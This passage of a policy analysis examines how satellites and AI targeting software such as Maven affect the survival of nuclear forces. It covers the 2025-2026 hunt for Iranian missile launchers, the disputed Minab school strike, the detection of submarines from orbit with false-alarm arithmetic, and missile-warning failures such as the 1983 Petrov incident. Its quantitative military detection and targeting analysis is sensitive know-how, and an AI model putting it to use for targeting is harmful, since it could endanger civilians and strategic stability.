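The programme to track airborne targets has a firmer schedule. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX $4.16 billion to put an initial constellation in orbit by 2028, and it expects second and third generations by 2035, according to Military Times' *SpaceX awarded $4 billion Space Force contract to track airborne threats* (2026). It asked Congress for $7.06 billion for the programme in fiscal year 2027, but by November a Senate bill proposed $6 billion less than the Air Force department had hoped for. The Space Force awarded a second round of contracts, worth $615 million, to Rocket Lab, STR and a company it did not name. MeriTalk's *Space Force Awards $615M for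 Second Round of Aircraft-Tracking Satellite Contracts* reports that the service wants several sensing technologies to avoid depending on one.

Airborne moving target indication (AMTI) satellites could weaken a rival's retaliation by helping fighters and air defences intercept bombers and cruise missiles on their way to American targets, though they pose no direct threat to missile trucks. The Space Force intends to send the satellites' tracks to the units that control weapons. In the survival model, ground moving target indication (GMTI) raises the chance of finding a launcher, while AMTI raises the chance of intercepting bombers and cruise missiles. A rival who sees the United States investing in both has reason to consider their combined effect on its ability to retaliate.

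### Unequal exposure

China is also building satellites for surveillance and targeting. Fetter and Sankaran report that it launched more than 400 in the two years to 2024, but they do not say how many carry radar or can detect moving vehicles. Chinese GMTI would threaten American nuclear forces much less than American GMTI threatens Chinese ones, because the United States has no mobile intercontinental missiles. Its land-based missiles sit in 400 silos at known locations, and Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security* points out that an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each. During the Cold War the United States studied road-mobile missiles and missiles in tunnels but dropped them as too expensive and complicated, according to a 2021 Congressional Research Service report cited by Asia Times. Chinese radar could still help find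 warships, or bombers that have moved to other airfields in a crisis.

Road-mobile missiles have been central to the credibility of China's deterrent since the early 2000s because they allowed units to leave their garrisons and wait in concealed field positions. An agreement to limit satellites that detect moving targets would therefore protect Chinese and Russian launchers. Washington has no obvious reason to offer one, because the United States would lose a useful conventional tool and gain little protection in return.

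The United States has conventional reasons for wanting radar satellites that track moving targets. They would replace the retired JSTARS aircraft and let commanders follow tanks, air-defence vehicles and ships in places where aircraft can no longer fly safely. But the same radar can follow a nuclear launcher just as well, and the Space Force has chosen to serve Indo-Pacific Command first, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force, IC prep to launch more sats*. At his confirmation hearing in July 2026, General Douglass Schiess, now head of the Space Force, listed moving-target satellites and the ability to disrupt Chinese military space systems together as a top priority for deterrence (Wolfe, 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*).

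Chinese planners can count American satellite launches and read these statements, but the survival of their missiles depends on things they cannot see: how slowly a truck must drive to escape the radar, how long the gaps in coverage last, and how often the software mistakes an ordinary truck for a launcher. They also know that Israel destroyed many of Iran's launchers in 2025, a campaign that CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* treats as a warning for China's mobile forces. A cautious planner may therefore keep crews in the field longer, or ask for more missiles, even before the United States has any satellites designed to follow a truck.

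## The search for Iran's missile launchers, 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a field test of hunting mobile missile launchers took place in Iran, which had hundreds of them and no nuclear weapons. Israel attacked Iran's missile force for twelve days in June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked it together from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April, and American forces were still striking launchers in August, according to Kasapoğlu, in *Between Attrition and Adaptation*. The attackers had satellites, AI software, drones that could circle for hours and agents on the ground.

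### From the Scud hunt to AI

James Devine, a political scientist interviewed for The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026), thought that the survival of so many Iranian missiles should have surprised nobody, and recalled the search for Iraq's mobile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq used them to fire Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the American-led coalition sent aircraft to patrol the desert and destroy the launchers. Iraqi crews hid, drove out, fired and left within minutes, so a pilot who saw the flash of a launch usually found nothing to bomb. Aircrews reported around 80 kills, but the US Air Force's survey after the war could not confirm any of them.

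In June 2018 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Japan Times, that several classified Pentagon programmes were exploring AI that would search satellite images and other data for signs of a coming missile launch. The programmes also aimed to track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, and officials said their purpose was to protect the United States from a nuclear strike. Governments with nuclear missiles on trucks therefore had reason to watch how such software performed in Iran.

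### How Maven turns data into proposed targets

Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone video, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Google supplied the first software but declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 of its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is now the main contractor.

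The system combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and more than 150 other streams of data (the count in NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*) into one picture of the battlefield. Image-recognition software scans the images and marks objects that look like military equipment. Analysts can compare each mark with other evidence, which International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* says included the movements of Revolutionary Guard units, intercepted messages and the electricity use of suspected sites. An operator can then turn a detection into a proposed target. The software compares the aircraft and weapons within reach, suggests which to use and in what order, and presents the options to a commander, who decides whether to strike.

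When the 2026 war began, Maven also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Newsmax reports that Claude was meant to let more people query the system in ordinary language, which is a different task from recognising a launcher in an image.

NDTV reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day and that American forces made about 900 strikes in 12 hours. It also reports that the time from finding a target to hitting it fell from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Three weeks into the war, the Americans were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. These totals include ships, factories, headquarters and air defences as well as launchers, so they show how quickly the military could work through a target list but are weak evidence of Maven's ability to find a hidden mobile launcher. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and neither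 has published the number of launchers it found.

### How many launchers Iran lost

*Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) records that Israel's claims of Iranian launcher losses rose from half to two-thirds during the June 2025 war. After the war, Israeli officials said Iran had lost 80 per cent of its 500 launchers, according to a Times of Israel article reproduced in QOSHE's *Buried but not out, Iran's ballistic missiles remain potent threat despite airstrikes* (2026). That would have left 100, but eight months later, at the start of the next war, the Israeli military estimated that Iran had 470.

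Either Iran had built or repaired about 370 launchers, more than ten a week, or the claims of June 2025 were too high. There is evidence for both. Atashjameh explains that Iran mounts its launchers on ordinary commercial lorries and makes the parts at separate sites, so it can replace them cheaply and quickly. Israeli officials had said that the June strikes destroyed half of Iran's 3,000 missiles, but by December 2025 Israeli military intelligence judged the stockpile largely intact, with about 2,000 heavy missiles, according to Iran International's *Trump authorized Iran attack after Tehran rejected deal*.

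In 2026 the Israeli estimate of surviving launchers fell with each wartime announcement, while the American estimate rose after the ceasefire. The first Israeli claim appeared in Jewish News' *Half of Iran's missile launchers destroyed in first 24 hours*. The army's chief of staff made the second on 11 March, according to *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). Reuters published a third on 27 March, in a story Newsmax carried as *US Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (2026). The American estimates were leaked to CNN, whose report WTOP News carried as *Inteligencia de EE.UU. evalúa que Irán mantiene una importante capacidad de lanzamiento* (2026), and to The New York Times, where Entous, Haberman and Swan described classified assessments from early May in *US intel shows Iran retains missile capabilities despite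 Trump's claims*. The table applies every estimate to a starting force of 470 launchers.

| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Launchers left out of 470 |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Israel: 200 destroyed | 270 |
| 11 March | Israel: about two-thirds destroyed | about 160 |
| 27 March | Israel: more than 335 "neutralized" | at most 135 |
| Early April | US intelligence: about half intact | about 235 |
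| Late April | Israel: 200 destroyed, 80 shut in tunnels | 190 usable, 270 in all |
| Early May | US intelligence: about 70 per cent still in the field | about 330 |

Buried launchers explain much of the disagreement. Iran keeps many launchers in tunnels, and American planners were short of bunker-busting bombs, so they often chose to collapse the entrances rather than try to destroy the launchers inside. A launcher behind a blocked entrance counts as neutralised until someone digs it out. Jonathan Ruhe of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America says in the institute's *Buried But Not Out, Iran's Ballistic Missiles Remain Potent Threat Despite Airstrikes* that such strikes block a site completely but only temporarily. Entous and colleagues report that Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites by early May.

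The governments may also have counted different things. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), by FDD, a research institute that favours further strikes, notes that Israeli figures tend to cover only the missiles that can reach Israel. It estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, told senators that the press reports based on the leaks were "not accurate", but gave no number.

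After the war, the Israeli military said it had destroyed 200 launchers, the same number one of its officials had claimed for the first day alone. The first claim may have been too high, or five more weeks of hunting may have added few certain kills. Bloomberg reported in mid-March that Iran's launcher count had barely changed after a week of heavy bombing, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). Both explanations suggest that the attackers did best at the start, when many launchers were still at their bases.

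No government has published the number of launchers that kept firing, so the rate of fire is the closest public measure. Iran fired about 80 missiles at Israel on the first day, 60 on the second and 30 on the third, then 10 to 20 a day for the rest of the war, according to This Is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion's Impact*. By those figures, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the missiles Iran fired at Israel came after the third day. The daily rate fell by about 80 per cent. All but the highest estimates put the share of launchers lost below that, and some of the drop must come from crews who stayed hidden or saved their missiles. Keeping a crew in its tunnel is nearly as useful as killing it in a conventional war, but it is less useful against nuclear missiles, because a crew with one has to come out only once.

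Even with better intelligence, the size of Iran's missile stock was still uncertain in November 2026, when American officials estimated it at between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

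### What satellites, drones and agents each contributed

Published accounts give most of the credit to aircraft, drones and spies. On the first night of the June 2025 war, Israel reportedly used attack drones from a secret base inside Iran against launchers near Tehran, according to ISW's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025). Gunn argues in *How Iran's air defense systems were defeated so quickly* that Israel won control of the sky largely from the ground. About 200 fighter jets took part in the opening attacks, and the strikes killed the head of Iran's missile force and the officers who ran its missile, drone and air-defence commands.

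Israeli drones could then stay over western Iran around the clock. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) describes armed drones that searched for mobile launchers and hit some of them shortly before launch. The drones patrolled above launch sites that intelligence had already identified, according to Ynet's *Iran downs Israeli drones as fighter jets maneuver to evade air defenses*. Iran International's *Drones helped locate Iran missile launchers during June war, Israeli firm says* (2025) reports a claim by Elbit Systems, the Israeli maker of the Hermes 900 drone, that this model helped find dozens of concealed launchers. Elbit has an interest in the claim, but the claim fits the other accounts.

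Gaps between satellite passes and the flight time of long-range missiles protect a mobile launcher. A drone circling overhead removes both protections because it watches continuously and its weapon arrives within about a minute, while the operator still has the launcher in view.

Satellites are most useful against fixed targets. According to Janes, Iran's missile bases are mostly in mountain valleys, with tunnels for the launchers. The locations of the bases were well known. *The Main Launch Bases for Medium-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2026), by the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre, assesses the damage of June 2025 from free Sentinel-2 and Landsat images, which are too coarse to show a single truck, and uses sharper commercial images to follow the repairs. AI may well have picked out launchers in military images too, but the firmest evidence is of its use after detection, when Maven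 sorted targets and matched weapons to them. Israel, which did much of the launcher hunting, has its own intelligence systems, so its results are little evidence of how well Maven works.

### The Minab school strike

In the first days of the 2026 war, an American strike killed about 120 children at a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

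The role of the software is in dispute. Palantir says there is no evidence that its product was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If people had left an old entry in the target database, the original mistake was theirs, but a slower process might have caught it. The 900 strikes of the first 12 hours averaged one every 48 seconds. Nobody had to approve a strike in 48 seconds, because many teams worked at once and planners had prepared targets long before. But the pace left less time to check how old a record was, and automation bias would make people less likely to check.

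There is little evidence on whether such software protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no sign that it had reduced harm. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now stresses civilian protection.

The same kind of error could be far more dangerous against a nuclear-armed state. An old record might list a depot as ordinary ammunition storage after the state had moved nuclear warheads into it. An attacker working quickly through a long list of targets could then unknowingly hit part of a nuclear force, and the other side could not easily tell that the strike was a mistake.

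### Would the same methods work against Russia or China?

Control of the air is the hardest condition to repeat. Iran lost it within hours in 2025 and did not recover it, although its forces still shot down some drones. In 2022 Russia won control of the air over several parts of Ukraine, but lost it by the ninth day as Ukraine partly rebuilt its air defences, according to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*. China and Russia have far stronger air defences than Iran, and slow drones could not circle over their missile units while those defences worked. Drones have destroyed advanced air defences before. In 2020 Azerbaijan used them to find and destroy Russian-made S-300 batteries operated by Armenian forces, according to FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026). But keeping drones above Siberia would be much harder than destroying a few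 batteries in a small war.

Geography also helped the attackers in Iran. According to Janes, many Iranian missiles have ranges of 1,200 to 1,400 km, so they could reach Tel Aviv only from bases in the west, and the search could start there. An intercontinental missile can reach its target from almost anywhere in its owner's territory, and China is about six times the size of Iran and Russia about ten times. Even in Iran, Ruhe says, the attackers concentrated on the west and south and operated less in the interior, from which many missiles could still reach the Gulf.

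Russia and China are more exposed than Iran in one respect, because their launchers are easier to recognise. An Iranian launcher can pass for a commercial lorry because it is built on one. The largest Russian and Chinese launchers have sixteen wheels and few lookalikes on the road, so image-recognition software would identify them more easily, and neither country could replace them during a war. Decoys reduce the attacker's advantage. According to FPRI, two F-14 fighters that Israel bombed at a Tehran airport in June 2025 were either dummies or unable to fly, even though Israeli aircraft had been operating freely over the city for days. A state that has spent decades preparing for a nuclear attack can be expected to have better decoys.

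Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its opponents had time to search for its launchers. Iran fired 80 missiles at Israel on the first day of the 2026 war, and Israel kept hunting for launchers for five more weeks. In that time at least 16 warheads struck populated areas, according to This Is Beirut. If those warheads had been nuclear, the campaign would have been a catastrophe for Israel however many launchers it destroyed. An attacker facing a nuclear force has to destroy nearly all of it before the surviving launchers can fire.

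The survival model from the first section gives a rough idea of what such losses would mean for a nuclear force. Israel said it destroyed 200 launchers, about 43 per cent of Iran's force, on the first day of the 2026 war. If an attacker destroyed the same share of 100 nuclear missiles in one blow, 57 would survive, and 40 would get through a defence that stops 30 per cent. At the highest share claimed during the war, which took four weeks to reach, about 20 would get through.

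These percentages come from conventional bombing, and a nuclear attacker would do better against tunnels and bases. The Irish Times' *Inside Iran's underground missile cities* (2026) quotes an Iranian close to the government who boasted that bombers could do little against sites more than 70 metres down, and that one site fired again hours after B-52s struck it. Nuclear warheads that burst on or under the ground could destroy the entrances far more thoroughly. However, crews of launchers already on the road would still have time to drive away during a ballistic missile's long flight.

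### What a nuclear-armed rival could conclude

A Russian or Chinese planner who studied these wars could reasonably conclude that launchers left at known bases are in great danger in the first hours of a war, even from conventional weapons. The obvious remedies would be to send them out early in a crisis and to build tunnels with several exits, with machines ready to clear them. Ruhe says Iran adapted in a similar way during the June 2025 war, dispersing its launchers and changing its firing tactics. The planner could also conclude that AI lets an attacker strike what it has found much faster. There is no sign in the Iranian record that AI lets the attacker find everything.

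North Korea has more cause for alarm. It has nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, a territory less than a tenth the size of Iran and air defences much weaker than China's, and the 2018 report mentions it by name. But it is also good at building tunnels, and Iran learned some of its tunnelling from North Korea, according to The Irish Times.

Planners could reasonably fear more than these conclusions suggest. In 2025 Israel killed the commander of Iran's missile force and struck launchers from a base hidden inside the country, and it did not need to control the air first to do either. Entous and colleagues report that American commanders held back bunker-busting bombs in case of wars with North Korea and China, so Iran's tunnels did not face everything the United States could have used. Chinese planners could also worry about what would happen if enough moving-target satellites took over surveillance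 from drones.

American statements add to these fears. On 8 April the White House announced that Iran's missile arsenal "has been razed", but the same month the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). A rival that believes the intelligence assessment would see its own launchers as fairly safe once they have left their bases. But its planners, who have to guarantee retaliation, cannot rule out that American forces with more satellites and bombs could come closer to what the White House claimed. Because Maven's results are secret, there is no public evidence to settle the question.

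## Looking for missile submarines from orbit

Submarines are the most secure part of the American, Russian, British and French nuclear forces because they are hidden as soon as they dive, while missile trucks have to keep finding cover. Britain's nuclear force consists entirely of submarines. Of the United States, Russia and China, the United States keeps the largest share of its warheads on submarines, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). The United States has 14 Ohio-class submarines. In *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, Cote (2019) put the cost of replacing them at about $128 billion and agreed that critics were right to ask whether better sensors will make submarines harder to hide.

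### What sea water blocks

Sea water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. The 3-centimetre waves in the earlier radar examples fade within a few millimetres, so a radar satellite can measure the shape of the sea surface but nothing beneath it. Navies send orders to submerged submarines on radio waves many kilometres long, but waves of that length are useless for locating an object the size of a ship. Infrared cameras register only the temperature of the top fraction of a millimetre of water. Navies hunt submarines with sonar because sound travels far in water, but hardly any of that sound passes into the air.

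Blue-green light travels further through seawater than other colours. A reasonable figure for fairly clear ocean water is a loss of about 63 per cent of its strength every 20 metres. At that rate, a laser pulse sent down to a submarine at 100 metres would return to the surface with about one part in 22,000 of its strength, before any loss in reflection. For a submarine at 200 metres, it would return with about one part in 500 million.

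### Signs at the surface

An attacker in orbit therefore has to look for a submarine's effects on the water above it. A missile submarine is about 170 metres long and 13 metres wide, and it leaves a turbulent wake even at low speed. It can also set off internal waves, which travel below the surface along the boundary between warm upper water and colder, denser water. Both can cause faint surface currents that change the pattern of ripples, and radar can detect the change.

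Whether a submarine disturbs the surface depends on its depth and speed. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. A radar satellite might detect them in its sharpest mode, but only if the attacker already knew where to point it, because the modes that search wide areas produce images about ten times coarser. A submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable surface waves. These figures come from Stefanick's 1987 book, so the two articles do not independently confirm them.

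Chinese researchers reached a similar result in a 2017 simulation of radar images, which Stefanick quotes. The simulated radar could detect the wake of a submerged body under favourable conditions, but the chances fell sharply when the body was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. They also fell when the radar was far away relative to its speed. A satellite 800 km from its target takes more than 100 seconds to travel that distance, so water moving towards the radar at one metre per second is shifted by more than 100 metres in the image. Ordinary waves therefore smear the faint wake pattern.

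Lasers avoid this problem but have others. Interest in them grew after Chinese scientists proposed Guanlan, a research satellite mission whose laser would measure the upper ocean, and described it as a step towards a "transparent ocean". Stefanick calculates what a laser satellite would need to find submarines. A published model suggests that each pulse would need at least one joule, and a pulse of about five joules approaches the limit of eye safety. Because a satellite passes over about 7,000 metres of ocean per second, placing three pulses on a submarine ten metres wide would take about 2,000 pulses per second. At one joule each, that is about two kilowatts of laser power, a fifth of the power of the weakest laser weapons.

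Even then, if each pulse lit a spot ten metres wide, the satellite would search only about 6,000 square kilometres a day. Covering 3 million square kilometres would take about 500 days, or perhaps 50 if the operators left gaps between the search strips and relied on the submarine being long enough to extend into one. Clouds block the light, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time. The returning signal is also so weak that a modest light at the surface pointed upwards could mask or imitate it.

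### What AI could add

Software that recognises ship wakes in radar images is improving. *Domain Adaptive SAR Wake Detection* (2025) describes neural networks as more accurate and adaptable than older hand-designed methods. *On the Modelling of Ship Wakes in S-Band SAR Images* (2024) tested a way round the shortage of real examples by training a network on simulated images mixed with a limited number of real ones, then using it to classify real ships in images from the NovaSAR-1 satellite. Both studies dealt with surface ships. A navy could collect training images above its own submarines, but could rarely do so above a rival's because it seldom knows where they are.

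A recognition program can fail badly when it is given data unlike its training data. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise a missile viewed at a slant. When testers gave it data on several missiles viewed from nearly overhead, it was right 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success.

AI could also combine many images that are each too noisy to reveal a submarine's wake. Averaging cancels some of the random noise but preserves the signal, so sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of images. If a wake were one-tenth as strong as the noise in a single image, software would need about 1,400 images to detect it half the time while mistaking noise for a wake once in 10,000 tries. At one satellite pass an hour, collecting them would take about eight weeks. The software would also have to align the images along the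 submarine's path, which the attacker does not know.

### Why false alarms dominate a wide search

Suppose nevertheless that a radar satellite could detect 90 per cent of the submarines beneath it. Stefanick puts the patrol areas of Russian and Chinese missile submarines at about 3 million square kilometres each, and assumes five boats at sea in each. Suppose also that the software searches one area in cells of one square kilometre and mistakes an empty cell for a submarine once in 10,000 times. Fetter and Sankaran use the same error rate for software that looks for missile launchers among ordinary vehicles, and get about 100 false targets for each real one. This rate is generous for submarines, since Stefanick found no evidence that satellite radar can reliably detect deep, slow boats while keeping false alarms low.

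One search of the 3 million cells would produce about 300 false alarms and between four and five real detections. The American patrol area is much larger. Stefanick puts it at tens of millions of square kilometres, while Fetter and Sankaran estimate that American submarines could reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres, most of the world's ocean. The table assumes eight American boats at sea.

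| Patrol area (million sq km) | Boats at sea | False alarms per search | Real detections | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Russia or China) | 5 | 300 | 4.5 | 1.5% |
| 30 (United States, low estimate) | 8 | 3,000 | 7.2 | 0.24% |
| 300 (United States, high estimate) | 8 | 30,000 | 7.2 | 0.024% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 700,000 in the Russian or Chinese area and one in 42 million in the largest American one.

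Repeated searches can remove false alarms if they come quickly enough. After an hour, a submarine moving at 9 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 254 square kilometres. If false alarms fall at random, only about one in 40 will have another false alarm inside its circle on the next pass, so the 300 false alarms shrink to about eight false tracks. A third pass removes nearly all of them. But after six hours the circle covers about 9,200 square kilometres and contains 0.9 false alarms on average. The 300 alarms then produce about 275 false tracks, and further passes hardly reduce the number. Stefanick points out that beyond a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power. Current satellites revisit most parts of the ocean every few hours.

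So a large constellation with hourly passes would be a real threat if the other assumptions held, but two of them are doubtful. Natural false alarms are not random, because tides send internal waves out from the same undersea ridges every day, at speeds close to a slow submarine's. The radar may also detect a submarine less often than the assumed 90 per cent of passes. At 30 per cent, it would detect the same submarine on three passes in a row less than 3 per cent of the time.

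### Ports and departures

The same software can find submarines much more easily in a harbour. If a naval base has 50 berths and a program checks each of them every hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives one false alarm about every eight days. Stefanick writes that governments must assume satellites can detect submarines in port, under repair, or leaving on the surface. Planet, an American company, has 21 small camera satellites that together pass over a given place about six times a day. Radar satellites can also take images at night and through cloud. According to The Cipher Brief, AI can compare radar images taken at different times, detect a change and direct another satellite to look again.

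An attacker can learn from this how many boats are at sea and roughly when each one left. Knowing the departure time lets an attack submarine waiting outside the port start following at once instead of searching. Stefanick estimates how long a search would take if ten American attack submarines looked for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. The estimate assumes that their sonar works perfectly within 10 km and that the crews know which fifth of the area each boat is in. If the missile submarines keep moving, finding each with 95 per cent probability takes about 180 days, and the chance of having found all five after 60 days is about 10 per cent. By contrast, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled of Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American attack submarines were much quieter than Soviet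 boats then, an advantage that Stefanick does not expect to return.

Submarines in port are also targets, and one warhead may destroy several. Fetter and Sankaran extend their warning about launchers in garrison to submarines about to leave port. Sending submarines out early in a crisis protects them, but a rival that sees empty berths may take this as preparation for an attack.

### Small fleets and narrow exits

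Britain and France each have four missile submarines and may each have only one on patrol. If an attacker had an even chance of following any given boat, and each pursuit succeeded or failed independently, it would have an even chance of neutralising the whole British force at sea but only one chance in 256 of neutralising eight American boats. A new detection method would threaten all eight at once, so the outcomes would no longer be independent.

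The area to search is smaller where submarines must pass through a narrow strait. The main route from the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea to the open Pacific is the Miyako Strait, about 250 km wide, where the United States and Japan listen with sonar. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that it would take millions of magnetic sensors with a 5 km range to cover the whole American patrol area continuously. A line across the Miyako Strait would need about 25. The sensors would be in the water, because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance and is far too faint to measure from orbit.

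Russia and China respond to this exposure by keeping missile submarines in home waters, or bastions, where their own ships, aircraft and mines can attack forces hunting the submarines. AI may help the defenders there more than the hunters, since fixed sensors in familiar water supply continuous training data. Stefanick adds that radar on Chinese drones might detect American attack submarines in the Yellow Sea, where shallow water would force the submarines to sail close to the surface and sometimes fast. But Chinese missile submarines there would also lack the protection of depth, and the South China Sea offers them better cover.

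### The case for alarm and the replies

*Transparent Oceans?*, a report from the Australian National University by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, concluded that future technology will probably make the oceans broadly transparent and that techniques for hiding submarines may not keep up. An article from City St George's, a London university, argues that although one odd sound may mean little, AI software could combine it with other data to produce a confident detection. The software could also work without tiring and learn to forecast where submarines go. According to Asia Times, David Stupples expects the oceans to become transparent in the mid-2030s.

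Combining sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. If two sensors each give a false alarm in one of every 10,000 empty cells, for unrelated reasons, both would do so in the same cell only once in 100 million. That rate is lower than even the largest patrol area requires. However, both sensors must detect the submarine for this to work, and a deep, slow boat may not register on either.

Horowitz argues that underwater drones would struggle to track submarines because they have little room for batteries and communicate poorly through water. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known straits, would require so many sensors that, in Horowitz's view, better AI alone could not make the system work. Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones able to pass a trail to one another over 10 km, and the sound of their messages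 would probably give them away.

Sanchez (2026) examined space-based sensors, quantum sensors, AI and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection. Sanchez judged the improvement incremental and considered a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

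Public claims still give planners reason to worry. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a five-layer Chinese network stretching from the seabed to space. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim such a system would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent, although two analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, attach significant caveats. Chinese planners also have reason to worry, because the head of US Pacific Command said in 2018 that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered".

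### Evidence that would change the assessment

In a convincing demonstration, a satellite would find a submarine at patrol depth and speed, in ordinary weather, without prior information about its location. The results would have to include the false alarms over at least a million square kilometres and show that the software could track the submarine for days. A government that succeeded would have strong reasons to keep the result secret, so changes in naval behaviour may appear first. The US Navy sends its missile submarines out alone, and replacing them has been its top shipbuilding priority since 2013. If it began to escort them or keep them near home, that would suggest it had learned of a threat.

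Stefanick expects any ocean-wide tracking system to be visible long before it works, leaving time to prepare jammers and decoys. This is more reassuring for the United States than for Russia or China, because the new American reconnaissance constellation is already in orbit, and its engineers could change the software that searches the images without launching anything.

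## AI in missile-warning satellites

Silo missiles, bombers and parked launchers, unlike submarines at sea, depend on early warning to survive a first strike. Satellites usually provide the first sign of an attack. If the satellites miss an attack, a state may lose these forces on the ground, and its leaders may respond to a false alarm by starting the war that the forces are meant to prevent.

### From a hot plume to a decision

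A large rocket burns its fuel for three to five minutes, and its exhaust radiates strongly in the infrared. Much of this radiation comes from hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, at wavelengths that the same gases absorb in the lower atmosphere. The ground therefore looks dark from space at those wavelengths, so a rocket above the thickest air stands out as a bright moving point. American satellites also use wavelengths that pass through the air, and Military Times reports that they often detect a launch within seconds of ignition. Software compares the point's brightness and path with those of known rockets and estimates roughly where the missile is heading.

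A missile's heat source disappears when its engine stops. The warhead then coasts, small and cold, until it rises above the horizon of a ground radar. Such a radar can detect an object 500 km up from about 2,400 km away. The United States has radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain to cover the polar routes from Russia. Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, notes in *On the Precipice* that coverage is thinner in the south because the United States closed its radars in Texas and Georgia (Hays, 2026).

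American rules call for two independent sources of evidence that use different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, because a single cause is unlikely to produce errors in both. As the evidence comes in, officers, the defence secretary and the president join a series of conference calls. Hays puts the total warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines.

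The time for a decision is much shorter than the missile's flight. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a satellite detects it after one minute, and radar confirms it after 12. If crews need the last five minutes to check the order and launch, the president has 24 minutes from detection but only 13 from confirmation. If the flight takes 15 minutes and radar confirms the missile after six, the president has four minutes from confirmation. These timings are illustrative, and officials would spend part of the available time reaching the president.

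### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received a report that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile. The report came from Oko, a satellite system that the Soviet Union had put into service only the year before. The computers rated the report highly reliable, and within minutes they reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad.

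Oko's satellites flew in elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields from the side, almost along the edge of the Earth. This angle was meant to show rising missiles against black space and keep reflected sunlight out of the sensors. That night the Sun, a satellite and a missile field lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds directly into the sensor, and the software classified the flashes as rocket exhaust.

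Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later said that an American first strike would surely involve hundreds of missiles, that he knew the system was new and had faults, and that colleagues watching the satellite's optical picture could see no launch. Ground radars showed nothing either, but missiles at that stage would still have been below their horizon. He recalled being about fifty percent confident, and he could not be sure until the missiles should have arrived.

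Horowitz's claim that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine is a little overstated. Petrov's job was to report. His superiors would have decided whether to fire, and they would also have had radar data before the missiles arrived. But they would have had to decide within minutes, with an officer's report confirming an attack.

The United States also had false alarms in 1979, when a training tape fed a simulated Soviet attack into the warning computers, and in 1980, when a faulty chip produced false missile counts. Hays notes that both put nuclear forces on heightened alert. The sensors were working properly both times, and the fault lay in the computers between them and the commanders. Officers found the error by checking directly with the sensor sites. Software that combines data from many sensors would also sit between the sensors and the commanders, and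 if it replaced the separate reports, officers would have nothing to check it against.

### From a few high satellites to many low ones

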